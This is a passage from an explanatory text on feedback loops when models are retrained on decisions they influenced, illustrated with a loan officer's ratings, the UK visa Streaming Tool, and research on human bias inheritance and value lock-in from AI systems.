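A bank could measure d by asking officers to record a decision before they see the score. But the Colombian committees behaved differently as soon as they knew a score was coming, so those decisions might differ from the ones officers would make with no score at all.

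## What happens when the model is retrained on decisions it influenced

Even if a bank knows how often its officers defer to a choice model, it must still decide whether to train the next model on their decisions. Some of those decisions repeat the old model's output.

### The retraining equation

Suppose the loan officer rates applicants from 0 to 100 and lends at 50 or above. Without the model, she would now give applicants like the plumber an average of 57, because she has seen several such businesses do well. The model learned from her older ratings and still predicts 47.

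Call her unassisted judgement j and the forecast f. She enters the model's rating in a share d of cases and her own in the rest, so the average rating she records is (1 − d) × j + d × f. A model fit to these records will predict that average:

f(next) = (1 − d) × j + d × f

If d is 0.8, the next forecast is 0.2 × 57 + 0.8 × 47 = 49, which is two points closer to her judgement. Subtracting j from both sides gives

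f(next) − j = d × (f − j)

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the error by d. The table shows what happens to the initial error of ten points.

| Deference rate (d) | Error after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Rounds until the forecast reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Never |

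Here the model's errors shrink with feedback, although people often worry that feedback will make them grow. They shrink slowly if deference is high. If the bank retrains once a year, the model will start recommending loans for people like the plumber after two years at 80% deference and after seven at 95%.

At 100% deference, the records contain none of the officer's own judgement, so retraining on them leaves any model unchanged, whether it starts at 12 or 47.

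### When the screen displays only a word

The equation assumes that the officer copies a number. Many systems display only "Lend" or "Refuse", and then the error may never shrink.

Suppose the screen displays "Refuse" whenever the model gives the officer more than a 50% chance of refusing, and she follows the screen in 80% of cases. Even if she has changed her mind and would now lend to every applicant like the plumber, she will still refuse 80% of them. The next model will learn that she refuses 80% of them, and the screen will display "Refuse" again. If the screen had started with "Lend", the same officer would have lent to all of them, and the screen would have kept displaying "Lend".

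At any deference rate above 50%, the screen never changes from the word it starts with. At 30%, "Refuse" lasts until her own refusal rate falls below about 29%. The problem is that the screen shows the same word for a 51% chance of refusal as for a 99% chance, so when she obeys it, a forecast barely better than a coin toss can enter the records as a firm refusal.

### Stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought these loops into machine learning theory in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. When the officer copies ratings and d is below 100%, the only stable point is 57, her own judgement. When she follows a word and d is above 50%, there are two stable points, one for each word.

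Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond smoothly and weakly enough to changes in the model, and if the measure of error meets certain conditions. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that point by a factor below 1. For the officer's ratings, with squared error as the measure, that factor is d.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it. A bank that retrains its model and gets the same one back might take this as a sign that the model is right, but at 100% deference, retraining would return any model unchanged.

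A stable forecast can also differ from what would have happened without it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.3 percentage points for every point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is then about 64%, which is accurate only because somebody announced it. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

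In some cases, repeated retraining never leads to stable predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow up with those at high risk. If the follow-up keeps these patients out of hospital, the next model may learn to rate such patients low-risk. Staff then stop following up, the patients are readmitted, and the model after that rates them high-risk again.

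*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proved that a random mixture of successive models can be stable even if no single model is. A mixture is stable if no single model would have predicted the resulting data noticeably better. Under some common measures of error, fitting each model to all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, can produce such a mixture. This stability would do little for the patients, who could still gain and lose follow-up as the forecast moved above and below the cut-off.

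### What retraining can recover

Influence can also be strong enough to make forecasts grow without limit. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case by assuming that the average result has two parts:

average result = α × s + β × f

Here s is a stable signal that the model did not cause, α is the signal's strength, and β is the strength of the model's influence. The retraining equation is the special case in which s is the officer's judgement, α is 1 − d and β is d.

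Hardt's example is a video platform that promotes the videos with the longest forecast viewing times. Suppose that quality alone would earn video A two minutes of viewing and video B one minute, and that each minute of forecast viewing adds 1.5 minutes of actual viewing. Each round of retraining then produces higher forecasts than the last. Developers can stop this with regularisation, a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero. If the penalty halves each new forecast, the forecasts settle at four minutes for A and two for B. These are too low, since people actually watch for eight minutes and four, but the two-to-one ratio between A and B is correct.

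Hardt proved that retraining with a large enough penalty recovers the ranking implied by the stable signal, however strongly the model pushes results towards its own forecasts, provided that the signal isn't zero. It generally doesn't recover the right level. If 90% of a click depends on how the platform ranked an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality, but with no penalty an error takes between six and seven rounds to halve.

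This is less reassuring for the plumber than it sounds, because the stable signal is whatever the model didn't cause, including the officer's prejudices. If she rates applicants from one neighbourhood eight points too low, a successfully retrained model will learn that eight-point error along with the rest of the signal.

The ranking can also go wrong if she defers more for some applicants than for others. Suppose she would rate two groups equally, at 12 points above the bank's average, but she defers in 50% of cases for the first and 95% for the second. Developers often add a mild penalty for reasons unrelated to feedback. If that penalty shrinks each new forecast by about 9%, the model would end up predicting 10 points above average for the first group and only 4 for the second.

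Hardt's main results also assume unlimited data. If the officer defers to the model 95% of the time, only about 20 of 400 new decisions are the officer's own, so one unusual month could noticeably shift the model.

### Estimating the feedback from successive models

Hardt shows that three successive models can reveal how strong the feedback is. In the officer's case, the forecasts at 80% deference are 47, 49 and 50.6. The first change is 2 points and the second is 1.6, and 1.6/2 = 0.8, which is d. The bank can then work out her own judgement:

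j = (49 − 0.8 × 47) / (1 − 0.8) = 57

It could correct the model immediately instead of after ten more rounds of retraining. Unlike the usual way of estimating d, it also wouldn't require hiding the model's output from anyone.

The method is sensitive to small changes in her judgement. Suppose her judgement rises from 57 to 58 between the first retraining and the second. The third forecast is then 50.8 instead of 50.6, and the bank would calculate d as 1.8/2 = 0.9 and her judgement as 67 rather than 58. Hardt notes that successive changes no longer isolate the feedback if the signal itself is moving. A bank could use the method as a rough check, but it shouldn't reset its lending standards based on three forecasts.

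### When judgement keeps moving

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes in the data caused by the model's own use from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. Developers usually deal with outside changes by retraining the model. Retraining works less well if the new data mostly repeat the old model's output.

Suppose the local economy is improving and the officer's own ratings rise by v points each round. If the forecast is L points behind her now, retraining will leave d × L of that gap, and her judgement will have moved another v points in the meantime. The gap stops changing when L = d × L + v, which gives

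L = v / (1 − d)

The decision-maker follows the forecast in only a share d of cases, so her decisions lag behind her judgement by d × v / (1 − d) on average.

| Deference rate (d) | Forecast trails by | Decisions trail by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2v | v |
| 0.8 | 5v | 4v |
| 0.95 | 20v | 19v |

If her ratings rise by one point a year at 80% deference, the forecast ends up five points behind them and her decisions end up four points behind. More retraining on the same kind of records won't close the gap. At 95% deference, the bank eventually decides applications by roughly the standards she held 19 years earlier. The lag is the same if the economy is getting worse, but the bank then lends too freely.

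The bank may not notice, because deference hides most of the disagreement. Suppose that the officer, when deciding alone, used to agree with the model in 85% of cases and now agrees in 70%. If she defers to the model in 80% of all cases, the agreement that the bank observes falls only from 97% to 94%. If the bank investigates whenever observed agreement drops below 90%, her agreement when deciding alone would have to fall below 50% to trigger an investigation.

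Counting overrides makes the change easier to see, since they double from three in 100 to six. But they would also double if her judgement stayed the same and her deference rate fell from 80% to 60%. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is out of date or she has become more sceptical of a model that is as good as before.

Testing the new model on recent decisions doesn't solve this. The old model influenced those decisions, so a new model that resembles it will score well.

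### Other kinds of feedback

A decision can affect later data in several other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted their feedback loops into five kinds, according to what the decision changes. The table applies these kinds to lending.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
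| Sampling | Who applies | People with short accounts hear that the bank refuses them and stop applying |
| Individual | The person | Without a van, the plumber loses work and becomes a worse risk |
| Feature | What the records show about the person | A borrower repays a loan and his credit score rises |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to |
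| Outcome | The result being predicted | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

A choice model that learns from decisions it influenced comes closest to the outcome loop, because it predicts the officer's decision and its forecast changes that decision. Several loops can operate together. Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial versions, in which people deliberately change their behaviour to get a better result, and note that feedback can reduce bias as well as reinforce it.

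The sampling loop may be the hardest to detect from inside an organisation. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. If those users stop using the assistant, the company's new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. Its average accuracy among the remaining users could still rise, so the company might not notice the problem.

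### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

The bank might try to avoid the officer's influence by training the model on repayment instead of her decisions. It then faces the problem of selective labels (the model loop in the table), because it knows whether borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have.

This makes some mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose 6% of applicants with short accounts would default, and the bank stops lending to any group whose estimated rate is above 11%. If the bank's estimate is too low, it keeps lending, sees the defaults and corrects the estimate, but if its estimate is above 11%, it stops lending and gets no further evidence. A bank that has made 50 such loans has about an 8% chance of seeing six or more defaults through bad luck, which would put its estimate at 12% or higher.

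Lenders call their attempts to fill this gap reject inference. The simplest method is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers with similar files. Suppose the officer lent to 20 of 100 applicants with short accounts, and one of them defaulted. The method would predict a 5% default rate for the other 80, or four defaults. But if she interviewed all 100 and picked the 20 who seemed most reliable, 12 of the others might have defaulted, and the bank's records would look the same either way.

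A lender can also check whether refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. This provides evidence only about people whom another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms. If a bank assigned applications to officers at random, it could compare lenient officers with strict ones, as researchers have done with bail judges. None of these methods provides evidence about applicants whom everyone refuses.

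### The visa streaming tool

From 2015 the British Home Office, which runs the country's immigration system, used a program called the Streaming Tool to sort visa applications. The tool used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). An official then made the decision. The Home Office (2020) confirmed that one of several criteria was a list of nationalities that officials could lawfully examine more closely. It refused to publish more about the tool's method and data, partly because people might use the details to manipulate the system.

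The 2017 report *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, by the government's independent immigration inspectorate, gives figures for visitor visas decided in Croydon in January and February of that year.

| Rating | Applications | Visas issued | Decisions expected per official per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 35 |
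| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 25 |

Managers were supposed to review decisions that went against the rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one. Decisions that matched the rating needed only general quality checks. Even so, officials went against the ratings more than 3,600 times in the two months, and only five managers were available to review these decisions. Officials were clearly not following the ratings automatically, since they granted nearly half of the red applications.

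The inspectors warned that the tool risked becoming "a de facto decision-making tool". Their inspectorate's later report, ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, found that some officials thought the department relied on the tool too much. Managers replied that officials still had to weigh all the evidence.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, challenged the tool in court. They alleged that it discriminated by race and contained a feedback loop. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that a nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstays. Being on the list led to red ratings, applications rated red were refused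 more often, and those refusals could keep the nationality on the list.

This could trap a country on the list. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally good, and officials normally refuse 10% of them. A country goes on the list if its refusal rate exceeds 15%, and a red rating raises the rate by 20 percentage points. If one country has a bad year and reaches 16%, it goes on the list. The list then influences officials' decisions, as the word "Refuse" on the screen influences the loan officer's. In later years they refuse 30% of that country's applicants, so it stays on the list, while the other country's rate remains 10%.

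On August 3, 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an announcement by the charity's own barristers, calls this the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. The challenge got the tool withdrawn, but no court ruled on whether it was discriminatory or whether the loop made it irrational.

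The Home Office's own account shows that nationality counted, and the inspectors' figures show that officials refused red applications far more often. Neither shows how many refusals the ratings caused, since red applications were supposed to be weaker. UK Human Rights Blog reports that Foxglove cited the inspectors as saying the tool "had become" a de facto decision-making tool, but the inspectors only warned of that risk.

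An accident in Croydon might have provided better evidence. Staff told the inspectors that somebody had once temporarily deleted a question, which turned some applications from green to amber. Comparing their refusal rate with that of similar applications the tool had rated green would have shown how much the colour itself affected decisions.

The Home Office brought back a list of nationalities in October 2021 as part of the replacement system. Neal (2023), then the chief inspector, reported in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that a nationality can qualify because of asylum claims or because of refusals under two immigration rules on false information and deception. He concluded that the new system appeared to comply with equality law and that officials were generally deciding applications on their merits.

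Counting only these refusals makes a loop less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose 4% of applicants from each of two countries submit false documents, but only one country is on the list. Its applicants get closer checks, which catch all the false documents, while ordinary checks catch half of those from the other country. The listed country will have a refusal rate of 4% and the other 2%. Officials told Neal that they refresh the list twice a year, and each time these figures would seem to justify keeping the first country on it.

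### Ways to break the loop, and their costs

The most direct remedy is for the loan officer to record her own rating before she sees the model's. If the bank fits the next model only to those ratings, d in the retraining equation becomes zero. She can still adopt the model's rating afterwards, so applicants still benefit from a good model.

Recording 500 unassisted ratings would take her about 133 extra hours if each one takes 16 minutes longer than checking the model's rating, as a full review did in the Texas admissions system. Knowing that a score is coming might also affect her ratings, as it affected the Colombian loan committees.

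Hiding the output in randomly chosen cases avoids that problem if she knows that no score will follow. But it helps little if developers then train on those cases together with the rest. Hiding 10% of outputs lowers an overall deference rate of 80% only to 72%. If her judgement moves by one point a year, the forecast will trail it by 3.6 points instead of 5. Training only on the hidden cases cuts the lag to one point, but leaves developers with a tenth of the data.

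If the model improves decisions, withholding its forecasts also means that some applicants whose cases are chosen will get worse decisions so that the bank can learn. That may be acceptable for a van loan, but a hospital would find it harder to justify withholding the results of a good cancer detector.

Keeping the records from before the model existed is cheaper, and it prevents the model from learning only from ratings it influenced. But it also means that outdated ratings keep affecting the model's forecasts. Suppose the bank always gives half the weight to old ratings, which averaged 47, and half to new ones. If the officer's own judgement is now 57 and she defers to the model in 80% of cases, the model will settle at about 48.7, below the 50 needed for a loan.

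Keeping all the old records has a similar drawback, because it slows the correction of errors. Hardt analyses language models that learn from a mixture of human text and text from earlier models. If each new model learns only from the latest mixture, and the share of human text stays fixed, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round. If developers keep all the old text, it shrinks much more slowly. The same calculation applies to the officer. Suppose the bank starts with one round's worth of old ratings and adds an equal number each round, discarding nothing. At 80% deference, the ten-point error is still 6.6 points after ten rounds, compared with 1.1 if the bank uses only the latest ratings.

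A model trained on outcomes no longer predicts the officer's decisions, but selective labels remain a problem. The surest way to deal with them is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If 15% of them default, 100 such loans will cost the bank about £52,500, on the plumber's figures. If only 6% default, the bank will make £69,000 and learn that it has been refusing profitable customers. Either way, the bank may have to wait years to find out, because a borrower can default long after he buys the van.

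Courts have less freedom to experiment, since few people would accept a judge releasing dangerous defendants at random to improve a data set. Outcome data can show how many released defendants missed court, but not how many missed hearings would justify keeping one more person in jail.

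## How past values become fixed

In the retraining equation, the loan officer's own judgement stays at 57 however often she reads a forecast of 47. But reading the forecasts may gradually lower her judgement. Retraining would then raise the forecasts as her judgement fell, until the two met somewhere between 47 and 57.

Suppose that in each round of retraining her unassisted judgement, j, shifts a fraction k of the way towards the forecast, f. There are now two equations:

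f(next) = (1 − d) × j + d × f

j(next) = (1 − k) × j + k × f

With d = 0.8 and k = 0.2, the forecast rises from 47 to 49 in the first round, while her judgement falls from 57 to 55. After the second round they are 50.2 and 53.8, and both eventually settle at 52.

In every round, the forecast moves 1 − d of the way toward the decision-maker's rating, where d is the deference rate, and her rating moves k of the way toward the forecast. Her share of the total movement is therefore k/(k + 1 − d), which is also the original model's weight in the final mixture. At 80% deference, that weight is one half if k is 0.2 and one fifth if k is 0.05. The table shows the rating at which both settle.

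| Deference rate (d) | Final rating if k = 0.05 | Final rating if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 52 | 49 |
| 1 | 47 | 47 |

At 95% deference and k = 0.2, the final rating is below the 50 needed for a loan. The officer would have lent to the plumber if she had never seen the model, but she ends up refusing people like him even when the screen shows no forecast.

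The bank can't detect this from later data. If it hides the model's output in some cases, her ratings will match the hidden forecasts, which will look like proof that the model has learned her judgement. The check based on three successive forecasts fails too. The bank would calculate from 47, 49 and 50.2 that her own judgement is 52, but that is only the value her ratings and the forecasts are converging on. Training on ratings she records before seeing each forecast helps, but if she still reads the forecasts afterwards, the original model keeps a weight of k/(k + 1), or one sixth when k is 0.2. To find the 57, the bank would need ratings from just before she started using the model.

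### Do people learn a model's mistakes?

Several experiments suggest that k is above zero. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on which of two colours covered more of the image. Some participants saw suggestions from a supposed AI, which was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about all ten that had one particular mix of colours.

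In the second experiment, participants with the AI misclassified 35% of those ten samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers removed the AI, participants who had used it still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned in the AI's direction on evenly split samples, which the AI had never classified. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed, although about four in five participants had noticed that it made mistakes.

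In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), Vicente and Matute repeated their test with a comparison group that had never had the AI's help. After the AI was removed, the error rate was 24% for people who had used it without a warning, 15% for users who had read a warning that AI can be wrong, and 6% for people who had never used it. The rate for warned users was not significantly different from that of either other group.

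These figures give a rough estimate of k. In the second of the 2023 experiments, people alone were wrong about 5% of the critical samples and the AI was wrong about all of them, so moving from 5% to 18% covers 14% of the distance between them. The third experiment gives 28%, and unwarned participants in the 2026 replication give 19%. A k of 0.2 is therefore realistic for one short session with a new task. But the researchers tested people within minutes, and the participants had no experience with the task. An officer with twenty years in lending would probably shift less after each forecast, though she would also read thousands of them.

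There is less evidence about professionals. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria, much as the Colombian loan committees seem to have learned to work out the score.

The two-way equation may be too optimistic in assuming that the model learns people's average judgement accurately. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that a model can exaggerate a small bias. In their study, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition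 model trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

The model amplified the bias because its training data was noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on nearly perfect answers with a bias of three percentage points towards "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because the bias was the only pattern to learn. In the same way, if an officer's decisions are otherwise erratic, a choice model trained on them can turn her slight prejudice into certain refusal.

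New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the model's answer for each group and could change their own. Before this, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, they did so 61% of the time, counting only the answers they gave before seeing the model's answer for that group. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. When participants believed the model's answers came from a person, they drifted less, to 55%.

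Learning from a model is useful if the model is right. In another of these experiments, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became better at judging the direction of moving dots on their own. The officer would likewise benefit from a high k if the model's 47 were closer to the truth than her 57. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the effects last, and they ran the loop only once, without training a second model on the drifted judgements.

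### What keeps values from changing

Value lock-in occurs when the priorities behind past decisions persist because the process for revising them has stopped working. A bank that reconsiders its priorities every year and keeps them isn't locked in, even if its decisions look the same as those of a bank that is.

People usually revise normal practice after somebody departs from it or after it has visibly bad results. Deference to the model makes departures rare, and an officer who has come to agree with its forecasts no longer wants to depart from them. Bad results also stay hidden when the mistake is a refusal.

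Even complete repayment records could correct only some of the officer's mistakes. They can't show how much the bank should care about turning away a good customer, or about a borrower who repays by going without heating in winter. If a model has learned an old answer to these questions, no future event will prove that answer wrong.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) considers this problem for panels that choose which new ideas a company should develop. Rejected ideas that nobody built have no sales figures to train a model on, so for these the paper suggests using AI to make the strongest case for an idea before the panel scores it. A bank could likewise show the officer the best argument for lending to the plumber, rather than a forecast that she will refuse him.

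*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, studies lock-in with equations of the same form as the two above. In its hypothetical setup, everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a model of its user's values. The model follows the user's values, and the user's values shift towards the model. But the user also learns from a social environment that changes over time and rewards some values more than others.

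This learning prevents the user's values from freezing entirely, but the assistant slows them down. Let v be how far the environment moves in each round and w the share of the gap that the user would close by learning from experience. Leaving out social influence and random change, the equations imply that the user's values trail the environment by

(v/w) × (1 + k/(1 − d))

where d is now the share of its old model that the assistant keeps at each update. If v is one point and w is 0.2, a user without an assistant trails by five points. With d = 0.8 and k = 0.2, the user trails by ten.

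In a model by Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. A user may therefore not notice that the values are out of date. The researchers call the result a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind changing circumstances. They conclude that an assistant's pull towards its record of the user's values should adapt as conditions change.

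The model from Tomašev and colleagues measures values by how well they suit the environment, which is a large assumption. A person who refuses to adopt a cruel new custom would count as lagging behind. The researchers acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity and say they are making no ethical claim.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back to people, and learn them again, until a population becomes confident in false beliefs that are hard to change.

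In one mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps taking independent measurements, which are noisy but right on average. The users also tell a chatbot what they believe, and the chatbot combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each user treats this report as new evidence, although it partly consists of what she told the chatbot earlier. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's opinion as independent of their own.

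Every trip from the users to the chatbot and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. If the product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily. Chance errors in the earliest measurements then swamp everything learned later, and Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to settle on a wrong number. If the product is 1 or less, the group finds the right one.

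With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above a tenth for lock-in. With a single user, the product exceeds 1 only if she or the chatbot gives the other's belief more weight than the other does. A loan officer with her own model is therefore at less risk of lock-in than a large population sharing one, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The result also assumes that nobody realises the evidence is circular. A user who knew that the chatbot had learned from her could discount its agreement.

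Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 artificial agents run by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with different opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", run by the same model, which had seen all their opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that the loop can produce uniformity, but the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics. The agents may also have been unusually easy to persuade because they and the authority used the same model.

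The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted messages as diverse if two random concepts tended to be far apart in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

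Diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the hypothesis because developers train new versions on more recent human data. A further analysis covered the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

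Falling diversity is weak evidence of lock-in. People's messages to a chatbot show what they want from it, and a new version might attract a narrower range of requests because it is especially good at some of them. A person can also ask about fewer moral topics without becoming more certain of anything. Lock-in also requires that beliefs resist contrary evidence, which a year of messages can't show. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell after the switches.

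Evidence about human forecasters points the other way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the typical errors of language models with those of people who forecast world events. The models' errors had a correlation of .87 with those people made before ChatGPT's release, so the models probably learned them from human writing. If people had then relearned these errors from chatbots, the correlation should have stayed high, but after the release it was −.28. The paper notes that the questions may have changed, so this doesn't rule out an influence, but it is the opposite of what a simple loop would produce.

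### Many decision-makers, one model

If two loan officers use the same model, each one's decisions also influence the other's, even if they never meet. Suppose one would rate the plumber at 57 and the other, at a different branch, at 41. With separate models that both start at 47, and with d = 0.8 and k = 0.2, the first officer settles at 52 and the second at 44. The plumber gets his loan if he tries both branches. With one model trained on both officers' decisions, they both settle at 48, and both branches refuse him.

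Sharing a model can do harm even if it makes every bank more accurate. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. Only one good applicant in 1,000 is refused by all three. If the banks adopt a shared model that wrongly refuses 5%, each bank makes half as many mistakes, but all three now refuse the same 50 good applicants in 1,000. Real loan officers' mistakes aren't independent, so the difference would be smaller. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this risk a possible "monoculture of advice", building on work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on algorithms that many organisations share.

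Uniformity also removes a way of finding mistakes. If the branch that lends to people with short account histories does well, the other branch can learn from it. Once both follow the same model, they can no longer compare the results of different lending decisions.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse a society whose members share an AI model. If the society has only one person, their equations reduce to the two-way equation. If it has many, each person starts with one piece of private evidence, then learns from acquaintances and from the AI, which is trained on everyone's current beliefs. Society learns well if the belief it settles on is close to the average of all the original evidence.

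A model that updates slowly is a problem for a single officer because her outdated view keeps influencing her for longer. Acemoglu and colleagues found that fast updating is the greater danger for a society. People listen mostly to their own group, which reinforces the majority's beliefs, and a fast-updating AI learns those beliefs and repeats them to everyone, including the minority. If updating is fast enough, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves learning across different kinds of society. Local models trained on people who know about a particular topic improve learning, and replacing them with one global model makes learning worse on at least one topic. A bank might therefore do better with a model for each region than with a national one, if each region has enough data.

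Uniformity is not inevitable. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that people may use different models, ask different questions or distrust the answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance of creativity and diversity.

### Were the original choices settled?

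A model fit to one set of a person's choices represents those choices as the person's view, but people often answer the same moral question differently a few days later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs appeared in every session, with only the order of presentation changed.

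When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants in the larger of the two studies departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time or less. For controversial pairs, participants across both studies did so between 10% and 18% of the time. Studies of other moral questions have found similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) presented people with dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others, in three sessions about a week apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, between 8% and 20% of participants switched sides.

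Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a controversial question 86% of the time. A developer who asks her once has a 14% chance of recording the other answer. Asking three times and taking the majority reduces that chance to about 5%. A choice model also learns from many cases, which averages out much of the temporary variation in a person's answers, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. If the variation is random, unstable answers are therefore partly a reason to use a model.

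In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how 404 people chose who should receive a kidney, over at least three sessions each. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6-20% of the time on average, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. For the least stable people, models fitted to one session usually became less accurate over time.

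Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. If they got tired, a developer should prefer their earlier answers, but if they worked out what mattered to them, the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell from choices alone why somebody changed. Averaging all the sessions would be right if the answers varied at random, but wrong if participants really changed their minds.

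The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so doctors might be steadier. But two weeks is a short time, and a doctor's priorities could change much more over a career. A model that influences her could turn an opinion she held for one week into one she holds for years.

### Precedent and fitted patterns

Following past decisions is often right, because it treats similar applicants alike and lets them plan when to apply. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that a person whose values change should give some weight to her past values as well as to her current and expected future ones. On that view, even an outdated model may have some authority.

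Institutions were also slow to change before they had models. Senior loan officers train junior ones, who pick up their habits, so k was above zero long before lenders used forecasts. A model is in some ways easier to correct than a habit. Collier exposed the prejudice in the St George's program with a single test, and a programmer could have deleted the penalties in minutes. Nobody could have tested or edited the admissions panel that way. But someone with authority must be willing to check the model, and an earlier complaint at St George's had no effect.

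Courts have a well-developed way of following past decisions without always having to repeat them. A precedent is an earlier ruling that later courts treat as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. Like a choice model's forecast, a precedent connects a new case to old decisions, but the two differ in what a judge can do with them.

A precedent normally comes with reasons. Suppose a bank had a written ruling that officers should refuse applicants with short accounts because the bank can't check their invoices. An officer could point out that the bank now checks invoices with customers, so the reason no longer applies. She could also argue that this plumber is different because he works only for the local council, which publishes its payments. A pattern of 80 refusals in 100 cases comes with no reasons she could dispute. She can show that the plumber is unusual only if the model's data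 include what makes him unusual.

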